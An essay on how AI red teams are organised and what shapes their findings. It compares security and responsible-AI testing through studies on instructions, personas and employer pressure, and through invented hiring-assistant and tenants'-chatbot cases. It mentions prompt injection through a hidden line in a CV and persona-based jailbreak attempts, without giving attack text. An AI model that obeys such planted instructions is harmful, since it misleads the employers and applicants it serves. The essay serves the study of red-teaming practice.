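OWASP, a software-security organisation, published its *GenAI Red Teaming Manual Version 1.0* on 20 October 2026. The manual is a current example of a security method that also covers safety. Its eight phases are planning, reconnaissance, attack surface mapping, exploitation, persistence, impact assessment, reporting and remediation. OWASP wants findings to be reproducible and outcomes measurable, and a well-designed comparison of shortlisting rates can meet both requirements.

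The order of the phases suits the hidden line in a CV better than the nine-point shortlisting gap. For the hidden line, a tester learns how the assistant reads documents, finds where an applicant's text enters, gets an instruction through, and checks whether the attack keeps working. To investigate the gap in the same order, the tester has to reinterpret several phases. Reconnaissance could mean finding out who applies and which past hires the assistant learned from. Exploitation could mean submitting 1,000 ordinary CVs, and persistence could mean checking whether the gap returns in the assistant's next version.

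Impact assessment is the sixth phase, although responsible-AI practitioners and Microsoft's red team would both start with it. A tester who finds nothing to exploit in the fourth phase may never ask which applicants miss out on an interview. The team can avoid this by defining the impact during planning and deciding then who at the employer would have to fix any problem.

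## Is it training, instructions or the employer that decides what gets found?

Suppose the red team for the hiring assistant reports the hidden line in a CV but not the nine-point shortlisting gap. Its members may have missed the gap because they were trained to look for intruders, or because their instructions asked only for attacks. Or their employer may not have wanted to hear about discrimination a week before launch, and so may have given them neither the time nor the data to find it. The report would be the same in each case, but the remedy could be to hire different people, rewrite the instructions or change who runs the test, depending on the cause.

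Majumdar and colleagues more or less assume that expertise matters. They expect technical teams to find weaknesses in a model, policy experts to find conflicts with regulation, and ethicists to find conflicts with people's values. *Reality Check* (2025), which argues for new ways to evaluate AI's effects in the real world, predicts that members of the public will notice failures that expert red-teamers may not anticipate, such as failures across languages and cultures. Both predictions are plausible, but neither is a measurement. Three recent studies come closer to measuring what shapes red-teamers' findings, and each mainly addresses one of the explanations.

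### Searching or detecting

Alvarado Garcia and colleagues interviewed 22 people who make or reuse red-teaming datasets and found two views of the task. Twenty people treated it as a search. One called it "a very hard exploration problem", because a prompt can be any combination of words and nobody can try them all. These twenty had no list of right answers. They wanted many successful attempts that covered as wide a range as possible and differed by more than a few words.

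The other two treated red teaming as detecting bad content. One looked for contradictions between a model's answers in a conversation, and the other for hate speech that users had tricked a chatbot into producing. In this approach, testers decide in advance what counts as bad, label examples of it and measure how well their results match the labels.

The two groups also measured success differently. The searchers used the attack success rate, along with coverage and diversity. The detectors used measures such as the F1 score, which combines precision (the share of flagged items that really are bad) with recall (the share of bad items that get flagged). Suppose reviewers have labelled 100 of the hiring assistant's summaries as demeaning, and a detector flags 80 summaries, 60 of them correctly. Its precision is 60/80 = 0.75, its recall is 60/100 = 0.60, and

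F1 = 2 × 0.75 × 0.60 / (0.75 + 0.60) ≈ 0.67.

Someone who wants a higher attack success rate will look for more prompts that work, while someone trying to raise an F1 score will study the 40 demeaning summaries that the detector missed and the 20 harmless ones it flagged. The second person will learn a good deal about what "demeaning" means but won't notice a harm that nobody labelled. Neither measure would reveal the shortlisting gap.

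The researchers attribute the split to training. They link searching to reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from rewards by trial and error, and detecting to natural language processing (NLP), which has a long tradition of sorting text into categories. The participants' self-reported expertise fits this explanation only loosely. Just two of the twenty searchers listed reinforcement learning, and three of the five people who listed NLP were searchers.

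Both detectors did come from those five. If background made no difference, the chance of that would be

5/22 × 4/21 ≈ 0.043,

or about 4%. This is a faint sign that training matters. But it rests on two people, and the researchers already knew everyone's background when they sorted the answers.

The detectors' projects could also explain their approach. The one who studied hate speech had collected forum posts in which users discussed how to "tame" a chatbot. Anyone with many such posts has to sort them, whatever they studied at university. This person also placed the project somewhere between hate-speech detection and jailbreak research, so they evidently understood both approaches.

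A better example of professional culture comes from a participant with a machine learning background, who disliked studies that only reword prompts because such work "does not contribute much in terms of technology". This view about what is worth knowing is close to what Knorr Cetina meant by an epistemic culture. Someone who holds it is unlikely to spend a week rewording questions about career breaks, even if that is the best way to find a harm.

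The study can't compare security with responsible AI, however. All 22 participants had backgrounds in computer science, 15 were PhD students and only three worked in industry. The researchers recruited people who had published datasets or related research and excluded projects on security exploits. Seven participants described their field as safety or security, but the study left out much of what a company's security team does. None of the 22 had worked on red teaming with anyone outside computer science. The differences are therefore between neighbouring branches of computer science. Professions that are further apart may differ more, but these interviews provide no basis for estimating how much.

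The interviews show more about how one person's judgement becomes another's starting point. Ten participants reused existing datasets and usually adopted their definitions of harm too. One spoke of an "inherited definition of toxicity". Two others took harmful requests from AdvBench, and another used BeaverTails, which has 14 categories of harm.

Some people used their own judgement. One removed about 100 copyright prompts from HarmBench because he disagreed with their labels. Another chose mostly requests about illegal activities, which seemed more serious than fake news about celebrities. But a reused dataset generally works much like a set of instructions.

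### Changing only the instructions

Instructions are easier to study than training because a researcher can change them and leave everything else alone. Feffer, Qian and colleagues did this in *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions* (2026), after reviewing 228 exercises and methods, 38 with human testers and 190 automated. They found that instructions vary in 13 ways, including how precisely they name a risk, whether they give examples or define harm, and their length, which ranges from a single line to more than 500 words.

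For the experiment, they took five real sets of instructions, which Anthropic, Meta, the Korean university KAIST, Gray Swan and the UK AI Security Institute had used with human testers. They had a language model rewrite each set to name physical harm, psychological harm or harm to people's autonomy. Each version named the harm at one of three levels of detail, from the general domain down to one specific harm. That gave

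5 × 3 × 3 = 45

sets of instructions. An AI tester wrote 100 prompts from each set and tried them on five models, which makes 22,500 attempts. After some responses failed for technical reasons, 20,812 remained. Another AI model scored each response from 1 to 10, and the researchers counted a score of 6 or more as a success. The tester and its method stayed the same throughout. It had no profession or boss, so neither could affect the results.

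About 17% of the attempts succeeded. To compare the influence of different choices, the researchers calculated how far a typical risk domain or model lies from the average. They expressed this in odds, the chance of success divided by the chance of failure. At a success rate of 17%, the odds are

0.17 / 0.83 ≈ 0.205.

A typical change of risk domain multiplies the odds of success by about 1.24, which raises the success rate by about three percentage points, to about 20%. A typical change of the model under test multiplies the odds by about 1.31, which raises the rate by about four points, to about 21%. Differences between extremes are larger. Averaged over the three levels of detail, about 20% of attempts succeeded for psychological harm and 13% for physical harm.

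Feffer and colleagues conclude that what testers look for affects the results nearly as much as which model they test. The exact figures come from only three risk domains and five models, so another domain or model could change them noticeably. All the factors in the analysis together explained only about 10% of the variation between attempts, so whether an attempt succeeded depended mostly on something else, such as the particular prompt.

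More specific instructions didn't reliably produce more harm. The success rate was 18.3% for the broadest instructions, 16.1% for the middle level and 17.3% for the most specific. Although the most specific instructions worked best for psychological harm, they worked worst for physical harm, partly because a well-guarded model tended to refuse when a prompt named a grave danger. A team that wants to know whether a model is safe in general may therefore need different instructions from a team that wants to check for one danger.

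Instructions with examples succeeded 21.7% of the time, compared with 14.4% for those without. Instructions with a definition of harm succeeded less often than those without one (15.1% versus 18.7%). The researchers suggest that an example gives the tester a pattern to imitate, while a formal definition may trigger a refusal.

These two results are weaker than the result for risk domains, because the researchers relied on the examples and definitions already in the original instructions instead of adding or removing them. Only Anthropic's and the UK institute's instructions had examples, and only Meta's and the UK institute's had definitions. Each comparison is therefore between two sets of instructions and three others that also differed in many other ways. For instance, Meta's original instructions told testers to avoid openly offensive wording and to keep messages to 30 words. Either rule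 could have lowered the success rate even if the definitions had no effect.

Even if definitions reduce the number of successful attacks, a team may still want them, because the attack success rate doesn't measure whether anyone else accepts the results. Testers who share a definition of "demeaning" may find fewer demeaning summaries but have an easier time defending their findings to a product manager.

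The largest limitation is that the testers were AI agents. Language models react even to formatting changes that don't affect the meaning, whereas a person can ignore an instruction, ask what it means or get bored with it. The researchers found the same main patterns when they repeated the experiment with a stronger model, but that tester was also an AI. They also cite research by Silk and colleagues showing that expertise affects how people interpret and question the way a problem is presented. A security engineer and a responsible-AI practitioner might therefore read "find harmful behaviour" differently, and an experiment with one AI tester can't detect that difference.

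### Testers with an assigned identity

Some researchers give an AI tester a persona, a description of the person it should imitate. A persona is an instruction, but it also mimics some of what people bring to the job. In *PersonaTeaming*, Deng, Jha and colleagues (2026) had an AI system rewrite harmful requests as different people might phrase them, then sent the rewritten requests to six models. The table compares the results with those from the same method without personas. A higher diversity score means the prompts share fewer words.

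| Persona | Attack success rate | Diversity score |
|---|---|---|
| None | 15.3% | 0.59 |
| Historical revisionist | 25.7% | 0.58 |
| Political strategist | About 21% | 0.55 |
| Stay-at-home mother | 14.3% | 0.57 |
| Yoga instructor | 13.3% | 0.63 |
| Various "experts", generated automatically | 22.3% | 0.63 |
| Various ordinary users, generated automatically | 16.0% | 0.67 |

The "expert" personas produced more harmful answers, while most of the ordinary-user personas made the prompts more varied. We can't conclude from this that security people would find more failures and responsible-AI people a wider range, because neither of the two named experts resembles a security engineer or a fairness specialist. The diversity score also measures wording, so two prompts that ask for the same harmful thing can count as diverse if they share few words. All the original requests came from HarmBench,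 so the harms were already set before any persona was used.

Personas can also be caricatures. One practitioner who tried the tool noticed that most of its prompts sounded like an outsider describing a group rather than a member of it. A team that used an AI "working mother" in place of real applicants might learn mostly how a language model portrays working mothers.

In Deng and colleagues' study, eleven practitioners wrote their own personas, and ten of them based at least one on themselves. They were more reluctant to push towards harmful content when writing as themselves than when writing as somebody else. "Writing 'I' felt too close and I kept pulling back," one said. Their training and employers stayed the same, yet they tested differently depending on whose voice they used. This suggests that framing affects human testers too, though the researchers didn't measure the size of the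 effect. They recruited participants through their own networks. Everyone did the exercises in the same order, so practice or tiredness may also have contributed to the difference.

The two professions could use the same personas for different purposes. A security tester would probably keep whichever persona gets past the model's safeguards most often. A responsible-AI practitioner could ask the same question using many personas and check whether the model treats them all equally well. Deng and colleagues recommend reporting the personas that failed to elicit harm along with those that succeeded. This would suit the responsible-AI practitioner, who needs the unsuccessful personas for comparison.

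### What the employer wants tested

*Organization Matters*, by Ren, Cheon and Li, examines the employer's influence through interviews with 17 people in China. Two contractors described the work as simulating an adversary, but a tester at a technology company said, "I'm here to test the systems and users," and spoke of judging how they responded. The evidence for a difference between contractors and in-house staff therefore comes from very few people. The published profiles list each person's role, employer and area of testing but not their professional training, so the contractors may have described the work as they did because they had security backgrounds.

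The evidence on keyword lists is more convincing. One interviewee worked for a large social media platform, where a bot wrote comments under users' posts. Four colleagues each monitored part of a list of words and discussed only the words on that list. Another interviewee tested a government chatbot with a list of four or five thousand sensitive terms, compiled by government agencies and by firms that monitor public opinion online. The testers tried to make the chatbot repeat the terms. A security engineer and a sociologist who received this list would look for the same words, so their training would hardly matter.

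An employer can also direct attention towards fairness. Two interviewees, aged 19 and 20, belonged to eight-person teams that tested for racial and religious bias. Neither seems likely to have absorbed a profession's culture by that age, so they probably looked for bias because it was their job.

Few interviewees used research on real users to decide what might harm users. When the researchers asked whom they were protecting, interviewees gave vague answers, such as teenagers or "only consumers" of a shopping platform. One company brought in users, but chose aggressive ones to help with the attacks. One exception was a contractor who described a survey that found older people who receive one false weather or disaster alert may never trust the technology again. A tester looking only for security flaws could easily miss that kind of harm.

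The researchers describe three organisational obstacles. One, "resistance", occurs when a finding would be expensive to act on. Eleven interviewees said testing started only after developers had built the software, and four said it sometimes started just before release. One contractor's team testing a weather-prediction system found that it could pause the sensors. The leaders were furious and ordered the team to stop. Another contractor's boss hinted on the fifth day of a test that the defenders ought to win.

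These were security findings, and serious ones, so responsible-AI staff aren't the only people whose findings managers resist.

"Inertia" occurs when testers know a system or its developers too well. One interviewee said that colleagues who knew how the developers had trained a model looked for faults in the training and fell into traps the defenders had set. A manager told another tester to use imagination and avoid any strategy already published online, since the engineers would have fixed those problems. This advice encourages new ideas, but nobody then checks whether the earlier fixes work.

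The third obstacle is "mediocracy", the researchers' word for doing just enough to avoid punishment. An engineer at an e-commerce company said it would "aim to be the second least" compliant firm on AI safety. In such a company, regulators largely determine what the red team looks for. If they penalise banned words and ignore unfair shortlisting, the company has little reason to pay for a test of shortlisting.

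Employers also decide who does the testing and how much authority they have. In one government project, six junior testers faced seventeen senior engineers on the defending side. Another red team consisted of four part-time interns. At one company, managers gradually moved the testing of AI-generated pornography from men to women, whom they considered less likely to quit. An intern who correctly identifies the nine-point gap may still have no way to delay the launch.

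The people who gave these accounts had an average age of 26, and more than half had done red teaming for under a year. Only two were women, and five were university researchers. Their managers might have described the same decisions as sensible priorities. Official lists of sensitive terms may be more common in China than elsewhere, but reluctance to change a finished product is probably common in many countries.

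### Why the explanations are hard to separate

In most real exercises, training, instructions and employer vary together, as they did in two of the original exercises behind the experiment by Feffer and colleagues. Gray Swan's instructions were for cybersecurity professionals, who each received $2,000 for ten hours' work in the style of a penetration test or bug bounty. KAIST's were for people who had experienced stereotyping in Korea, and it paid them $38. If the professionals reported ways into a computer system and the KAIST participants reported stereotypes, nobody could tell from those reports whether the people, the instructions or the organisation had caused the difference.

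*Red-Teaming for Generative AI* similarly found that none of the exercises it compared gave crowdworkers both open-ended instructions and generous resources. If crowdworkers find simpler failures than experts do, the cause may be a lack of expertise, or just a narrow task and half an hour to do it.

Each influence can also work through the others. If security engineers write a threat model about hackers, later testers may receive it as their instructions, so the engineers' training shapes the result even if those testers have never worked in security. Much the same happens when a researcher downloads a dataset and adopts its definition of harm.

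If an experiment gives security and responsible-AI people identical instructions and they find the same things, the result shows only that their training adds little once somebody else has told them what to look for. Their training could still have a large effect on what the instructions say.

Differences between the professions may also come from who chooses to enter them. Zhang and colleagues observe that some red-teamers try to provoke racist or sexist output. These people may have cared about prejudice long before they had any training in responsible AI. If so, the difference between the professions would be real, but a company couldn't reproduce it by sending its security engineers on a course.

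The influences of training, instructions and employer can occasionally be separated, as when Keith Hoodlet, a security professional, won the US Defense Department's bias bounty. But he volunteered, and most security engineers did not, so his case is weak evidence of what the others would have found.

### An experiment with both professions

None of these studies gave security-trained and fairness-trained testers the same system under the same conditions. A researcher could do so with the hiring assistant. The experiment might recruit 40 security engineers and 40 responsible-AI practitioners with similar experience of language models, and give them the same pay, time and access. Half of each group, chosen at random, would receive an open brief: find failures that the employer should know about before launch. The brief for the other half would also name unfair treatment of applicants as something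 to look for. Suppose these shares of testers reported the shortlisting gap:

| Hypothetical result | Open brief | Brief that names unfair treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Security engineers | 20% | 70% |
| Responsible-AI practitioners | 60% | 75% |

In these invented figures, the professions differ by 40 points under the open brief but by only 5 under the specific one. A result like this would mean that professional background matters mainly when the brief doesn't specify what to look for, and that a company could remove most of the difference by rewriting one paragraph. If the security engineers instead stayed at 20% under both briefs, rewriting the paragraph would not help, and the company would need different people or much more training.

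With 20 testers in each cell, the standard error of the 40-point difference is

√(0.20 × 0.80 / 20 + 0.60 × 0.40 / 20) ≈ 0.14,

or 14 points, so the experiment could detect a difference that large. To detect a 20-point difference equally well, it would need about four times as many people. At Gray Swan's rate of $2,000 each, even the smaller version would cost $160,000 in payments to testers. An AI tester is much cheaper, which may be one reason why researchers have so far varied instructions more often than professions.

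The researcher should also count how many people in each group find the hidden line in the CV. Otherwise the experiment would only measure how well people find the problems that responsible-AI practitioners specialise in. The judges shouldn't know who wrote each report, and they should come from both professions, since the two may disagree about what counts as proof.

To study the employer's influence, the researcher could tell half the testers that their report will go to a product manager who wants to launch next week, and the other half that it will go to an independent reviewer. If the first group leaves out more of the problems that are expensive to fix, the difference is due to the employer. The effect would probably be smaller than in a real company, because the testers wouldn't risk losing their contracts.

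Nobody can assign people to a profession at random, so even this experiment couldn't separate what security engineers learned from what they were like before they entered the field. A university could test the effect of learning by randomly assigning students with no background in either field to a course on threat modelling or a course on fairness, then giving them all the open brief. Any difference between the groups would be due to the courses, but a single term can't reproduce the effect of working for ten years with colleagues who agree on what makes a good finding.

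## Should security and responsible-AI testing be one team?

A company that needs a red team now can't wait for such experiments. It has to decide whether to put security and responsible-AI people on one team, and people who have written about the question disagree.

Their arguments are easier to compare on a single case. Suppose a city gives tenants a chatbot that explains their rights. When a tenant asks about an eviction notice in standard English, the chatbot usually mentions the deadline for contesting it. When a tenant asks in a regional dialect, the reply is shorter and chattier, and it leaves out the deadline more often.

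A tester writes 200 questions, each in standard English and in dialect. In 150 cases both replies give the deadline, and in 14 neither does. In 28 cases only the reply to the standard English version gives it, and in 8 only the reply to the dialect version does. The chatbot therefore gives the deadline 89% of the time in standard English (178 of 200) and 79% of the time in dialect (158 of 200).

Only the 36 questions where the two versions had different results help show whether dialect matters. If it didn't, each version would come out ahead in about 18 of them, with a standard deviation of √36 / 2 = 3. Standard English came out ahead in 28. Chance alone would produce a split at least this uneven, in either direction, about once in 800 such tests.

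So the gap is real, at least for these questions. But someone had to think to write the dialect versions, someone has to accept the result as a finding, and someone has to get the chatbot changed.

### Safety inside security, or security inside safety

Sinha and colleagues would give the job to security red teams with extra AI expertise. Those teams have already adapted to the internet, cloud computing and internet-connected devices, and extending their methods would be cheaper than building a second set. They also argue that a system can be vulnerable even if each part is safe on its own, and that good controls can secure a system with insecure parts. The same applies to the tenants' chatbot, where someone who tests only the language model would not notice if a separate program that shortens casual conversations cut the deadline from the model's full answer.

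Some people object that AI is fundamentally different from other software, so cybersecurity would impose the wrong structure on a field that is changing quickly. They want separate centres for reporting AI flaws and separate bug bounties. Sinha and colleagues reply that attackers exploit whatever kind of flaw gives them the easiest way in. That is a good answer about attackers, but it doesn't address ordinary users, such as a tenant who only wants to know about an eviction notice.

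The paper advises security teams to consult specialists such as psychologists or sociologists about social harms, but only if the goals of the test include those harms. The organisation that commissions the test sets its scope, and the red team must put that organisation's goals first. City officials worried about stolen data would have no reason to mention dialect, so nobody would consult a linguist. If they did mention it, a security team could probably run the test very well, since sending 200 pairs of questions is easy to automate. The team might still give the result low priority, because Sinha and colleagues rank problems partly by how likely someone is to exploit them.

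In *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems*, Khlaaf (2023) proposes the reverse arrangement, with threat modelling as part of a wider safety assessment. She reasons that a security threat is one kind of hazard, which is any condition that can lead to harm. She defines security as protecting a system from its surroundings, and safety as protecting the surroundings from the system. Her field is safety engineering, which deals with systems such as aircraft and self-driving cars and is separate from both security and responsible AI. Like CSET, she regards provoking a chatbot into harmful answers as closer to stress testing than to red teaming.

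Khlaaf stresses that a system can cause harm while doing exactly what its designers intended. Suppose the city asked for a chatbot that matches each user's tone. When a user asks a casual question, the chatbot gives a casual answer that leaves out the deadline, and a tester who compares the chatbot with its specification finds nothing wrong.

Her method starts by describing the conditions in which the system is supposed to work, an idea she takes from automated driving. Assessors choose one application and go through lists of the people involved, system parts, protected characteristics and assets, looking for hazards that arise when these interact. "Language" is on the list of characteristics, so someone has to consider it even if nobody suspects a problem. Assessors are therefore more likely to find the dialect gap than they would be if the client had to name it first.

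However, 19 characteristics and seven kinds of people make 133 pairs for a single application, not counting the people who oversee the system's decisions. A tired assessor may also test some characteristics only superficially, for example by trying the chatbot in Spanish and treating "Language" as covered.

Assessors then score each hazard by severity and likelihood. In one of Khlaaf's examples, a language model's biased output is "critical", the second-highest level of severity, and "occasional", which covers probabilities between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 10. For tenants who write in dialect, the extra chance of missing the deadline is 10 percentage points, at the top of that range. But if only one user in 200 writes in dialect, the extra errors affect

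0.10 × 1/200 = 0.0005

of all conversations, or 1 in 2,000, which is below the range. The risk to each of these tenants is the same, but an assessor who averages over all users would give it a lower priority.

Khlaaf criticises security scores as subjective, but this example shows that safety scores also depend on judgement. She concedes that it is hard to decide how much risk is tolerable, and that estimating the probability of AI failures is an open problem. Since she wrote in March 2023, Microsoft's red team has published a threat model in which the actor can be an ordinary user, so security methods can cover more of these failures than her contrast suggests.

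### Before there is a chatbot to test

Both proposals mainly concern how to assess a system. Majumdar and colleagues want mixed teams to be involved from the first idea through design, data, development, deployment and maintenance to the system's retirement. At the start, the team would ask whether the problem needs AI at all. The city might help tenants more by printing the deadline in large type on every eviction notice. Later, the team would ask which groups the training data underrepresent, and after launch it would monitor fairness and answer quality. A linguist could therefore raise dialect before anyone had built a chatbot, when the plan would be easiest to change.

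Keeping lawyers, ethicists and engineers involved through all seven stages is expensive, and the paper acknowledges that coordinating them would be a significant challenge. It also acknowledges that cybersecurity methods may not transfer to AI, which gives varying answers and depends heavily on its social setting. Finally, it says organisations don't have to address every risk their red teams find. That is realistic, but it means the city could choose not to address the dialect gap even if everyone on a mixed team agreed about it.

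Singh and colleagues also want red teams to examine the organisation that builds a system and the society that uses it. Ordinary routines can cause failures. For example, if the city judges its chatbot by how quickly conversations end, a tenant who gets a short answer and leaves without learning the deadline counts as a success. A red team that looked only at transcripts would not learn why nobody had noticed the missing deadline.

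Practitioners interviewed for the research described three kinds of expertise, and testing the chatbot requires all of them. A housing lawyer knows how much a missed deadline matters, a dialect speaker knows how tenants would phrase the question, and an AI specialist knows how to run the comparison. One security practitioner said "it is really hard to offend me" and did not see how someone like him could find restrictions that suited everybody. By contrast, a college student at the 2023 DEF CON contest made a model fail just by asking about her small home town in India.

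Another interviewee complained of "a lack of respect for expertise in testing" and said that companies recruit people with no relevant training. This complaint is compatible with the case for cultural expertise, because a dialect speaker may recognise a poor answer at once without realising that a convincing test needs hundreds of questions.

One observation by Singh and colleagues favours merging the teams. They found that people who study attacks tend to pay more attention to broad methods, such as simulations, than people who study harm to ordinary users. They suggest this may be because the traditional methods are easier to adapt to attackers. If so, responsible-AI testers could learn from security colleagues how to examine a whole organisation, as the field's own critics want it to do.

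### Lessons from content moderation

Gillespie and colleagues compare AI red teaming with the early days of content moderation. Social media companies realized they needed moderators only after users and journalists complained. At first the moderators relied on instinct, under a rule that amounted to "Feel bad? Take it down". AI red teams have similarly had to develop their own lists of harms, often while designers were still working out which harms to look for. Testers relying on instinct would easily miss the dialect gap, because no single reply feels bad.

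The comparison has limits. The essay's four writers all work at Microsoft Research, but they say they used no internal information and are not reporting a particular empirical study. Another important limit is that red-teamers have to elicit the harmful output themselves, while moderators judge material made by others.

Red-teamers may have to think like a sex trafficker or a terrorist, or write as someone with an eating disorder who wants dieting advice. Content moderators have developed post-traumatic stress disorder from repeated exposure to disturbing material. Red-teamers see similar material, and they may also suffer "moral injury", the distress of acting against one's own moral code. Gillespie and colleagues compare them with undercover police officers, who sometimes lose their sense of self. They cite a study that found similar psychological difficulties among red-teamers, moderators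 and data labelers, but describe the research on red-teamers as thin.

Employers can warn testers about upsetting material, encourage breaks and let people choose their topics or opt out. Counselling is less dependable, because testers with insecure contracts or demanding targets may not dare to take time off for it. Nobody used the on-call therapists at the DEF CON contest, and the organisers took this as a sign that the event was safe, but people may need help and not ask for it. Monitoring testers' moods can turn into surveillance, and employers may not want a record of harm for which they could be liable. Support from other red-teamers may help more, especially for people who don't want to describe the work to their families.

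Automation could spare people some of this exposure, but Gillespie and colleagues worry that it would make the remaining human testers easier to overlook and divert money from supporting them.

Advocates of security and safety methods also take workers' distress seriously. Sinha and colleagues recommend limiting testers' exposure and offering recovery services. Khlaaf's sample table of hazards lists the distress of a data labeller who has to read material promoting hate crimes against people of the labeller's own gender identity. The entry directly above it is a software error that makes a self-driving car accelerate out of control. A formal safety assessment has the practical advantage of giving the labeller's distress a risk score and a recommended remedy, like any other hazard.

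Testing for the dialect gap is less gruesome, but the city would still be asking dialect speakers to show, over and over, how a machine serves them badly. Gillespie and colleagues warn that such requests to marginalised people can become exploitative, and note that companies sometimes compensate outside experts with prestige or free access to their software. The city should at least pay dialect speakers what it would pay a security consultant for the same hours.

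### Getting the gap accepted and closed

A tester who brings a company one bad answer probably won't persuade it to act. "People push back," a practitioner told Singh and colleagues, because nobody can base a policy on a single example. Co-workers look for similar cases and check whether the pattern resembles a harm the company already recognises. If it doesn't, somebody has to define a new category, which the practitioner described as excruciatingly slow. The 200 pairs of questions would overcome the objection to a single example, but the company would still need a new category if its list of harms doesn't already include poor service to speakers of a dialect.

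A team that wins this argument still needs someone who can change the chatbot. A practitioner who trains models told Singh and colleagues that the people who know how to reduce a harm work at the developer, far upstream of the people at the customer who have the power to do it. In the tenants' case, the developer could add more dialect to the training data. But an auditor in the same study thought red-team findings might lead a company to adjust a large model but would not justify retraining it, because retraining costs millions of dollars.

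More simply, the city could add the deadline automatically to every reply about eviction, without knowing why the model treats the two versions differently. A security practitioner in the same interviews said that the remedy for a flaw in a model is often to change the software around it. Adding the deadline automatically would ensure that both versions get it, but the chatbot's advice on repairs or deposits might still be worse for questions in dialect.

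Neither the security engineer nor the linguist can order either repair, and merging their teams would not change that. Managers, and sometimes regulators or courts, control the developer's model and the city's software. Singh, Blili-Hamelin and Metcalf (2023), in *Can We Red Team Our Way to AI Accountability?*, argue that red teaming cannot by itself protect people from discrimination. It finds flaws in plans that already exist, so even a merged team would need laws, audits and impact assessments around it.

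### Facts, authority and priorities

Evidence could settle some of these disagreements. Researchers could study whether security testers write dialect versions without being asked, whether Khlaaf's lists lead assessors to failures that an open search misses, and whether mixed teams find problems that two separate teams overlook, as Majumdar and colleagues would expect.

The city cannot determine by experiment how large a gap to tolerate, or whether the team should spend its last week on dialect or on data theft. Two people may accept the 10-point difference and the statistics behind it and still disagree, because one thinks a leak of every tenant's address would be worse. More data on dialect will help resolve such disagreements about priorities only if they change someone's view of how serious the harm is.

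The dispute between Sinha and colleagues and Khlaaf is largely about authority, or what Abbott called jurisdiction, though it may look like an argument over definitions. Each side wants to fit the other's work inside its own, and whoever runs the outer assessment decides its scope and when to call in the others. Even if safety engineers define "safety" better, that is a poor reason to put them in charge of a red team. A better reason would be that they find more of the failures the city cares about, or get more of them repaired.

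Some arguments mix questions of fact with questions of authority. The security professional who won the US Defense Department's bias bounty is a counterexample to the claim that security teams don't look for bias. But even if security engineers were excellent at finding bias, the claim that security teams shouldn't decide what counts as bias could still be right.

### Three ways to organise the work

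The city, or the company that supplies its chatbot, could choose among three arrangements.

| | One merged team | Two teams with a shared intake | Security team with visiting experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who might notice the dialect gap? | A member who knows the dialect or tests for fairness | The responsible-AI team, or whoever reads the incoming reports | A visiting linguist, if somebody has already thought of dialect |
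| Who accepts it as a finding? | The head of the team | The responsible-AI team | The head of security |
| What could go wrong? | Urgent attacks crowd out slow comparisons | A report goes to the wrong team, or to neither | Nobody invites the right expert |

A merged team is most clearly better when a failure is both a security problem and a fairness problem. For instance, the app in Singapore's 2026 contest was far easier to break in Khmer than in English. If the tenants' chatbot has weaker safeguards and gives worse advice in dialect, a security engineer and a linguist on the same team may realise that they have found the same weakness, while in separate departments each might report only half of it.

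The disadvantage of a combined team is that one person sets its priorities. Suppose it has ten security engineers and two responsible-AI practitioners, and they learn of a serious attack in the week reserved for the dialect test. The head of the team will probably postpone the test, and could be right to do so. But if this happens every month, the team will do only security work, even though it includes responsible-AI practitioners.

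With a shared intake, both teams keep their own leaders and standards of proof, but all reports arrive in one place. Majumdar and colleagues describe a larger version, in which centres route reports of AI flaws by tag. Meta might subscribe to reports about one of its models, and a government agency to reports of flaws that affect cybersecurity. Inside a company, both teams could subscribe to a tag such as "language", so a report about dialect would reach the security engineers too.

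A shared intake can also reveal a pattern that no single report shows. Suppose dialect speakers make up 10% of users but send 14 of the 40 complaints about vague answers. If everyone were equally likely to complain, they would send about four. Someone who reads the complaints together may notice this, provided the form records how the tenant wrote. But people who expect bad service may not complain, so a total near four wouldn't prove that the chatbot treats dialect speakers well.

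Visiting experts cost the least, and a small company may have no other way to get a linguist's advice. They suit risks that the company already knows about. However, Singh and colleagues found that outside red-teamers often kept a safety problem from the company that had hired them, because reporting it might have brought it under a confidentiality agreement and stopped them from discussing it publicly. Companies also rarely told these experts what they had done about the findings. A linguist who never hears whether the city fixed the problem can't check the fix. The linguist also probably has no access to the counselling that employees get.

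Two teams with a shared intake look like the best choice for the tenants' chatbot, as long as the responsible-AI team has its own budget and can delay a launch. Without those powers, the team would be easy to ignore, and its members might achieve more in a merged team whose head does have them. This judgement comes from one invented case. The five main proposals give little help in checking it because they are based on principle, interviews and precedent, and don't compare the results of different team designs.

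A company with several similar products could compare the three arrangements by assigning them to the products at random. It could plant the same ten faults in a test copy of each product, including a hidden instruction that the product follows and a gap in performance between dialects. After three months, it could count how many faults testers had found under each arrangement and how many the product teams had repaired.
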